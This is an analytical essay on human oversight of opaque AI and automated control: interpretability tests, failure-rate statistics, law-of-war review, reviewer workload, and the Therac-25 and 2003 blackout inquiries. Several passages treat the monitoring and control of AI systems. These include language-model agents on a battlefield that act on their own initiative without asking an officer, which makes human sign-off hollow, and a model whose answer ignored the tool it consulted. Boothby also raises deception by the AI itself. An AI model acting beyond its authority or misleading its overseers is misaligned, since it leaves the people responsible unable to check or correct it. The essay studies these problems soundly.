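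Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by intervening on the model. In an earlier study, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is strong evidence that the model used the state to find the capital. The evidence for the 491 case is less direct, because an attribution graph only estimates each feature's influence.

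For now, these methods are tools for specialists investigating a decision afterwards, and are far too slow for an operator with seconds to decide. In 2025, Anthropic reported that tracing the computation behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort and captured just a fraction of it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since automated the labelling of attribution graphs, in a demonstration on a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B. English descriptions of activations are easier to produce, but each takes about 500 tokens, so a full set for a 2,000-token exchange would come to a million tokens, as long as several novels.

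### When part of an explanation is enough

Operators may not need a full explanation to catch mistakes. The source and date of the data may be enough to catch many of them. Suppose the screen showing the shop's proposed order of 110 units also showed that the warehouse count was nine days old. At 20 sales a day, about 180 of the counted units would have been sold since then, and the right order would be about 290. The planner could work this out even if nobody knew how a neural network had set the target.

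Even Rudin accepts that a partial explanation can expose some errors. She describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. She thinks either a readable model or an explanation of the opaque one would have revealed this. A saliency map highlighting the word would probably have been enough.

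*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while soldiers need to predict when a system will work and when it will fail. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of security software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard needed independent evidence and time to look at it, but did not need to know why the software made the mistake.

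Ordinary software can also record the source and date when the data arrive, so nobody has to rely on a model's account of itself. But these records cover only what a system received, which may not be what it used. In the 491 case, a log would have correctly shown that the model had consulted the tool, even though the model's answer came from elsewhere. An operator would have had to compare the two figures to notice. Checking the data also doesn't reveal a bad goal, since the controller that sent no formula to the valley had accurate, up-to-date figures.

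### How to test an explanation for a control room

An explanation is good enough for a control room if it helps operators catch the errors that matter there, in the time they have. Engineers could test this by planting faults, such as stale readings, swapped sensors and badly chosen goals, in 40 out of 200 recommendations. One group of operators would see the recommendations with explanations, and another would see only the recommendations. If the first group caught 30 faults and the second caught 12, and both wrongly rejected about the same number of sound recommendations, the explanations would be worth having. If the first group caught every stale reading but none of the bad goals, the control room would need another safeguard against bad goals.

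The group without explanations is essential because explanations can also make operators less careful. Wood warns that people may assume an explainable system needs less watching, and experiments have measured how explanations change reviewers' choices. The planted faults should therefore include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations.

Engineers should also test the explanation against the system. They can change a factor included in the explanation and see whether the output changes as expected, then change one that isn't included and see whether the output stays the same. If a breaker supposedly opened because sensor A was hot, lowering sensor A's reading in a simulation should keep the breaker closed. If it still opens, the explanation is missing something, such as a second hot sensor.

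Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one would be. If the readable model does as well, operators can use it and skip the tests of faithfulness. Otherwise, engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the system. That may be difficult, since Wood and Rebera point out that some systems are retrained every few weeks or months, which may be too soon to finish a full review of the previous version.

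## Whether a tested track record can replace understanding

Engineers who cannot explain an opaque system well enough for a control room can still measure how often it is right. On the accuracy-first view, people should choose whichever system makes the fewest mistakes in careful tests, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Withholding these drugs until somebody could explain them would not have benefited patients.

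A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

Human experts are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses relies on experience that she may be unable to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. The reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. Anyone who rejects a machine because it cannot explain its decisions may be holding it to a standard that the person it replaces would also fail.

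Refusing the more accurate system means accepting more errors. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, and a readable model misses 600 of them while an opaque one misses 400. A hospital that insists on the readable model leaves 200 more people undiagnosed. Rudin would reply that a readable model can often do just as well, but when it can't, the hospital has to justify the 200 additional missed diagnoses.

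The two sides disagree about a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics conclude that people must be able to understand how such a model makes its predictions, since a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might send home patients in great danger. Defenders of accuracy answer that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care. They would approve a system only for the task on which it was tested, as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, and would first compare it with current practice in a trial. That is a good answer, but somebody still has to notice that the two tasks differ. Testing the network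 on past records would not have revealed the difference, because its predictions matched those records.

A handler can rely on a search dog without knowing how it recognises a scent. Wood and Rebera cite Wood's 2024 argument that a skilled operator can get to know an AI system in much the same way, by learning the cues that show what it is likely to do and when it is near its limits. This works best if the system stays the same and gives such cues, as a tired dog does by slowing down. A neural network may give no sign that it is operating in unfamiliar conditions.

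Wood and Rebera do not think a good record is enough by itself. By default, they would leave an opaque system switched off unless it clearly improves matters. They treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and stress use up, and would have a commander consider an opaque system when she would otherwise run out. In their example, a commander can cope with an enemy build-up, but not if a second front opens as well. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and drones. But she would be relying on it in the most chaotic hours of the war, which its tests probably resemble least.

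### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

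For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about one failure in 333 trials. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects not seen in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. So even with drugs, doctors do not rely on the trial alone. They also report side effects after approval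 and can stop prescribing the drug.

Some systems have to be far more reliable than any drug. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

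Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking how long a system is likely to keep working. For an observer with no other knowledge, who has seen it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A billion clean hours therefore give only even odds of another billion.

In a NASA paper that same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

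Engineers normally establish reliability by calculation rather than by waiting for failures. For a bridge, they calculate the loads, then make it stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this method works poorly for software, which can fail on one particular combination of inputs even when no identifiable stress is too high. With a neural network, engineers also have no readable design to base calculations on. A track record therefore cannot replace understanding where failures must be too rare to count, which is also where understanding is most valuable.

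Backups help less than one might hope because different programs can fail on the same inputs. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report that when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being hard for every version. Networks that learned from the same data could easily share a weakness too.

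Simulation helps more, at least with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to reach their target. A system receiving one input a day, such as a stock controller that places a daily order, would need 1.3 years if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. But testers must also work out whether each answer was right, which may take much longer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

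### When the record stops applying

The $3/n$ rule holds only if the cases in the test resemble the cases in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that AI tests must include every important kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs. This is difficult because those proportions can change.

Suppose an AI that controls stock orders badly whenever its usual port closes, and 1 in 1,000 past orders fell during a closure. Testers who draw 1,000 past orders at random have a 37% chance of missing the fault, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If they miss it, they would conclude, correctly, that the failure rate was below 0.3%. If a war later closes the port for half the year, the AI will get half its orders wrong.

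An enemy can make a system fail more often than its test record suggests by choosing the cases it faces. If a recognition system fails on one image in a million, random tests will rarely find that image, but an enemy who finds it can show it to the system every time. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the enemy may also be able to influence what it learns. Homeland Security Newswire warns that distorted data could create weaknesses in how such a weapon adapts. Because certification covers only the version that was tested, the article proposes limits on where and when the weapon operates, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to switch it off or reassess it when its behaviour changes.

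Updates weaken a track record even without an adversary. A programmer who fixes one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time. Suppose a company retrains a system every 30 days and the system makes 10,000 decisions a day. If it makes no mistakes all month, the company can put that version's failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but by then it is replacing that version. The old record is still some evidence about the new version if the two are very similar, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

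### Whether good test results make a weapon lawful

The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force legal services, applies these rules to opaque weapons in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asks whether good test results can justify using a system if nobody knows how it turns data into an output. The system may have given the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer.

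The argument for allowing such a weapon is that these rules concern the effects of an attack, so a commander who can predict those effects well enough to comply arguably does not need to know how the weapon works. People also make mistakes, particularly as fighting speeds up.

Boothby argues that people can identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, but that doing the same with an AI's mistake may be impossible or take too long. This is only partly right, because if the armed forces keep the software and its inputs, investigators can rerun the decision as often as they like, which they cannot do with a soldier. But a rerun only confirms that the system fails on that input. Unless investigators understand the cause, they may not know which other inputs could also make it fail.

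Test results are also better evidence for some legal judgements than for others. Testers can easily score whether a system told a tank from a bus. They have no correct answers to score against when the question is whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, which depends on the particular attack. They could only compare the system's output with what officers and lawyers would have decided.

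Boothby expects governments to treat trust as a matter of degree and to set thresholds according to a system's function and the consequences of error. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a score of ten out of ten. Testing could never justify that score, because $3/n$ shrinks with more tests but never reaches zero.

Lawyers review a weapon for its intended circumstances of use, and they must review it again if those circumstances change. A measured failure rate also applies only to particular conditions, so the legal and statistical approaches fit together well. But Boothby adds a harder requirement, that testers list everything that could make the system go wrong, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI itself. Nobody can be sure that list is complete if the system is opaque.

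*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) suggests a more realistic goal, which is to limit the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not found. Developers test a system on independent inputs and list the kinds of failure they find. The $3/n$ rule then gives a simple bound on that chance. If testers finalize the list and run 3,000 more inputs without finding a new kind of failure, they can put the chance of one on the next input below 1 in 1,000. This requires test inputs that resemble those the system will receive in use.

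### Frequent decisions and rare ones

Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the $3/n$ rule, showing even a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. How long this takes depends on how often the system acts, as some hypothetical cases show.

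| Decision | How often | Time to collect 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock for a large retailer | 10,000 a day | 3 days |
| Adjusting a power plant's settings | 100 a day | 10 months |
| Responding to a grid emergency | 1 a month | 2,500 years |

Three days would not be enough for the retailer, because all 10,000 orders on one day come from the same network and reflect the same weather and holidays. They provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. A year of orders would be far more convincing. Mistakes show up within weeks as empty shelves or overfull warehouses, and the retailer can usually correct them. If an opaque system consistently orders better than the planners in these conditions, the retailer has little reason to reject it just because nobody can explain it.

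If a system passes all ten realistic drills for restarting a national grid after a total blackout, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%. For a decision to launch nuclear weapons, there are no real cases to count, and nobody can reverse a mistake.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing hazardous systems so that safety never depends on complex software being extremely reliable. One way is to add interlocks. In a power grid, a relay that trips when the current exceeds a fixed limit can protect a line from an opaque controller's mistake, and engineers can fully understand and test the relay.

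## The case for human judgement and the objections to it

Engineers can set a relay to protect a power line because they know in advance what current would damage it. Nobody can write fixed limits for every way a shipment or an airstrike might be a mistake, so many people want a person to make or at least approve the decision. They argue that people have information the system lacks, that someone must answer for the outcome, that the law of war requires human judgement, and that a person may hold back where a machine would act. Critics dispute each argument, and some also think the person is the weakest part of the arrangement.

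### Knowledge that never reaches the system

One argument for human judgement is that people may know things an automated system does not. A planner may know from a phone call that a bridge closed this morning, while an automated stock controller that sees only sales and delivery records will send the trucks anyway. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the same argument in courts and welfare offices, where officials have discretion so that they can respond to individual circumstances and to cases the rules did not anticipate. In a famous military example from 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false.

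Green objects that people often use this freedom badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. People also don't reliably add the context that software leaves out, because they give extra weight to the factors it highlights.

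Green concludes that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. That goes too far in the case of the bridge, because a controller can place better orders than the planner on ordinary days and still need someone to tell it about the closure. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. An override is much easier to justify when the reviewer has a specific fact that the system lacks than when the reviewer has a different opinion about the same data.

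### Someone to answer for the outcome

A court cannot punish a machine, but if an officer has to approve every strike, there is always someone to hold responsible. According to DKI APCSS, the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement.

The person held responsible may be the wrong one, though. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, but they had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators. They inferred it from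 a tank, and the inference was wrong.

After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish argues that certification rules push blame towards pilots, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

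Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer's software, partly because investigators had months to work before the story became public. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. A few famous accidents show how operators come to take undeserved blame, but not how often this happens.

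Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to introduce the system.

So the need for accountability is a poor reason to hold the operator responsible for everything. Operators can fairly be held responsible for what they could see and change, but the people who bought the system and set its pace should answer for the rest. Even the operator's share can be unclear. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not specify the standard for judging a commander who takes less than 90 seconds to order a strike recommended by an AI.

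### Oversight as an excuse

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can get round a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign off each one. None of the seven documents that require "meaningful" involvement defines the term precisely.

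Green mainly worries that such policies make people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may never change a decision, and that if it does change decisions, it has to be good enough to do so. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

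Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. He leaves room for better oversight. In some experiments, reviewers do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

### Judgements the law asks for

The law of war's rule of proportionality bans attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but it sets no numerical limit. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI makes applying such indeterminate rules more mechanical. A December 2025 draft text from United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons states that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed to comply with the law.

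The opposing view is that machines may comply with the law of war better than soldiers, who get angry, frightened and cruel. Megan Ezekannagha, quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), argues that AI can strengthen compliance when armies use it properly to direct fire against enemy artillery, because it helps them check targets and reduces uncertainty.

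Software might handle the factual part of a proportionality judgement better than an officer could, for example by estimating more accurately how many people are in a building. But how many civilian deaths would be excessive is a question of value, and if an army automates the answer, people still decide it, but earlier, when they program the software. Programmers who allow up to two expected civilian deaths for each enemy truck have made a proportionality judgement without knowing whether the truck will be carrying missiles or blankets.

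In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) ask what morally distinguishes a soldier's decision to make a lawful attack from the decisions of those who programmed and deployed a weapon to make the same attack. They doubt that the usual appeals to human dignity explain the difference, and argue instead that it lies in the fact that the soldier can still decide not to shoot.

### Choosing not to fire

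In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell, who said he was a poor shot, did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was so visibly a fellow creature. The philosopher Michael Walzer later used the story to point out that killing the man would have been lawful.

The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but generally does not require them. Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on harm and say that armies usually inflict less than it allows. If an army programs an autonomous weapon to attack every lawful target it finds, the harm rises to that ceiling, even if the weapon never breaks a rule.

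The obvious objection is that soldiers depart from the rules to kill civilians out of rage as well as to spare enemies out of compassion, and both must be counted. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they value the choice itself, whatever the motive. They accept that a weapon might still be justified if it greatly reduced suffering, and that designers might one day build restraint into weapons.

Their argument about choice generally does not apply to decision-support systems, because an operator can still refuse a recommendation. But these systems pose a different danger. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) presents an argument he developed with Shany that armies have often held back simply because they could not find enough targets. In his illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce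 50 a day.

With 18,250 targets a year instead of 100, a commander who used to attack half of them would have to decline 99.7% to keep to 50 strikes. If the commander still attacked half, and each strike was expected to kill one civilian, expected civilian deaths would rise from 50 a year to 9,125. Each strike might still be proportionate, and reviewers who checked every target for legality would find nothing to reject.

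Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not an empirical finding. It is an open question whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems, or would attack as many targets as people could find. He suggests presuming that a strike assisted by such a system is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Someone would have to define "high-value", and the defending side might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

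### The hardest part of the job

All four arguments assume that the person can do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a study of industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. After months of watching instead of practising, the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice may make the process swing back and forth, and may not know whether the fault or their own corrections are the cause.

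Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no time for this. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so operators cannot stay up to date by watching constantly. An alarm can alert them to abnormal conditions, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings does not guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

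Bainbridge considered it impossible for operators to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do. Her remedy was to have the computer use methods the operators can follow, at a pace they can match, even if this is less efficient. A neural network cannot easily work this way. But checking an answer can be easier than producing it if the reviewer has separate evidence, as when the guard looked at the video and saw no weapon.

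Operators benefit from practice, either running the plant manually for a short time each shift or using a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators get the least real experience. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training and written procedures, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to address.

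For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge herself wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that people had to be in the loop in cyberattacks until a few years ago because the software could not finish the job alone, and that now it can.

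Speed is a good reason to let an air-defence battery fire by itself at a missile that is seconds away. It is a much weaker reason for a planned strike on a building or next week's stock order, where the organisation largely chooses its own pace. Bainbridge found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

### Approving what an agent has prepared

Even an officer with plenty of time may have little left to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it), Davidovic (2026) considers agents built around language models. These agents plan their own steps, use tools such as sensors and databases, check the results, and repeat until they reach their goal. She focuses on agents that combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into a single picture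 of the battlefield. Davidovic argues that four features make these agents useful but also make a person's later approval meaningless.

| Feature | What the agent might do | What the approving officer did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone to look at a vehicle instead of asking an officer | When to ask a person, and how much evidence was enough |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" | What the evidence meant |
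| Goal-directedness | Split an order to control the air over a sector into tasks, then reorder them when a new radar track appears | What the order required in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Raise the threat level of a quiet area because similar radar data once preceded an ambush | Which past events mattered |

Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the omission best explains why the suspect was wrongly charged. Davidovic thinks human judgement has to be part of what best explains an outcome, and that a signature is not enough.

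One could reply that people exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic answers that the agent revises its plans so much in use that what those people intended no longer explains what it does. One could also reply that people can monitor the agent. She doubts they could keep up without a second AI agent, and with one they would be judging how well the software was working rather than whether the target was right. She calls a final sign-off in these conditions little more than "window-dressing".

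A human intelligence staff also decides what a commander sees, yet few people would call the commander's judgement empty. But the staff are people, and the commander can question them about their choices. A commander who relies on an AI agent could still ask it for the original video, or ask another unit to check the target. This would catch some errors, though it is hard to ask about evidence one doesn't know exists. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where the commander has no other source of information or no time to use one.

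She considers a ban unrealistic. Her proposals include more testing and some control rules that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule could stop the agent from adding any building to a target list until an officer has seen the original images.

It is unclear how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, battle-management software from the US company Anduril, has one at its core. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and the US military used language models in its war on Iran that year.

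### A thousand recommendations a day

The value of human review also depends on how often the system and its reviewers are wrong. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 10% are wrong. Reviewers who miss a fifth of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the correct ones would catch 80 errors a day but also reject 45 correct recommendations. Reviewers can trust a system too little as well as too much. Two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found aversion to machine advice, not automation bias, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

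| | Correct recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 855 | 20 |
| Rejected | 45 | 80 |

Review cuts the number of wrong actions from 100 a day to 20, at a cost of 45 correct actions. Leaving aside wages and delay, it is worthwhile if

$$80 \times \text{harm of a wrong action} > 45 \times \text{value of a correct action}$$

That holds if the harm from a wrong action is more than about 0.56 times the benefit of a correct one. Airstrikes would easily meet this condition, but 20 wrong strikes a day would still add up to 7,300 a year. Interceptors might not meet it if each of the 45 lost actions let a missile through.

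The same reviewers are less useful when the system is better. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, they catch eight errors a day and reject about 50 correct recommendations. For their review to do more good than harm, a wrong action must do over six times as much harm as a correct one does good. The reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since they would see so few.

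Adding a second reviewer, with either able to reject an action, would cut wrong approvals from 20 to four and raise rejections of correct actions from 45 to about 88, if the two made mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same misleading screen are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real reduction in wrong approvals would be smaller.

At 20 minutes a case, reviewing each recommendation once takes 333 hours a day. That requires about 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 eight-hour shifts a day. If each person works five shifts a week, the organisation needs nearly 60 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness. With only one reviewer on duty at a time, each case gets 86 seconds.

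The organisation could instead send reviewers only the 100 cases with the most at stake, which would keep one or two people busy at any hour. Ninety wrong actions a day would go ahead unchecked if errors were just as common among the other 900.

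## Accident inquiries in medicine, power, aviation and markets

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on what the reviewer can see. Accident investigators have recorded what people could see when control systems went wrong, and four of the best-documented cases involve a radiation machine, a power grid, an airliner and a stock market. In all four, the software followed rules written by programmers and learned nothing from data, so the accidents are evidence about automated control in general. Applying them to AI takes a further argument.

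### The Therac-25 and the missing interlock

The Therac-25, the radiation machine that Elish cites, could treat a tumour with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, which took about 100 times the current needed to treat a patient with electrons directly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, either magnets to spread the electrons or a target and filter for X-rays. If the machine fired at the X-ray current with the turntable set for electrons, a dangerously concentrated beam would reach the patient.

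Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

The best documented of these accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed that the machine had verified her entries and the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202.

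The manual did not explain the code. A sheet on the side of the machine listed it only as "dose input 2", which a technician later testified meant the dose was either too high or too low. The machine often stopped for minor faults, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. So the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. The display had shown an underdose because the beam was too intense for the detectors to measure.

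The software missed the operator's correction because she made it so quickly. After an operator entered a treatment, the software spent about eight seconds setting magnets, and a programming error made it miss any change made after the first part of that time. One part of the program then moved the turntable to the new setting while another kept the beam at the old one, and no part checked that the two matched.

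Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, though he needed some practice to type fast enough to trigger it.

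An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. Leveson and Turner report that at the University of Chicago, the bug blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using the machine and edited their entries in unusual ways. It injured nobody, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL had left many such interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Accident records rarely allow such a close comparison of two machines with the same bug.

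Fixing that bug would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because a different one caused a patient in Yakima, Washington, to receive an overdose in January 1987. The software added one to a counter each time it ran its setup routine, and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter read zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press "set" at that moment. AECL's correction was simple, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer trusted software corrections alone and also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable.

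AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no reason for the number.

### The 2003 blackout and the silent alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on computer alarms to alert them to important changes on the grid.

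| Time | On the grid | At FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | The alarm program stalls without any warning |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility calls about it at 14:32, but the operators have seen no alarm and do not pursue it |
| 14:41–14:54 | | The main server fails, then the backup; automatic pages go to the computer staff |
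| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm sounds |
| 15:08 | | The computer staff restart the main server but do not ask the operators whether the alarms work |
| 15:32–15:41 | Two more major lines hit trees | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that something is "seriously sick" |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects and the blackout begins to spread | |

For well over an hour, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. Some paper charts also misled them, because the pens kept drawing the last valid reading while the servers were down, which made the grid look steady. The sensors still worked, and FirstEnergy's system continued to send accurate data to its neighbours, so outsiders repeatedly telephoned with news that the operators did not believe. The regional coordinator might have warned them earlier, but an analyst there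 had switched off the automatic runs of its monitoring software to fix a problem, forgotten to switch them back on and gone to lunch.

The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected. This would have left some customers without power, but the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts. The operators thought nothing was wrong, so they had no reason to cut demand. Engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature.

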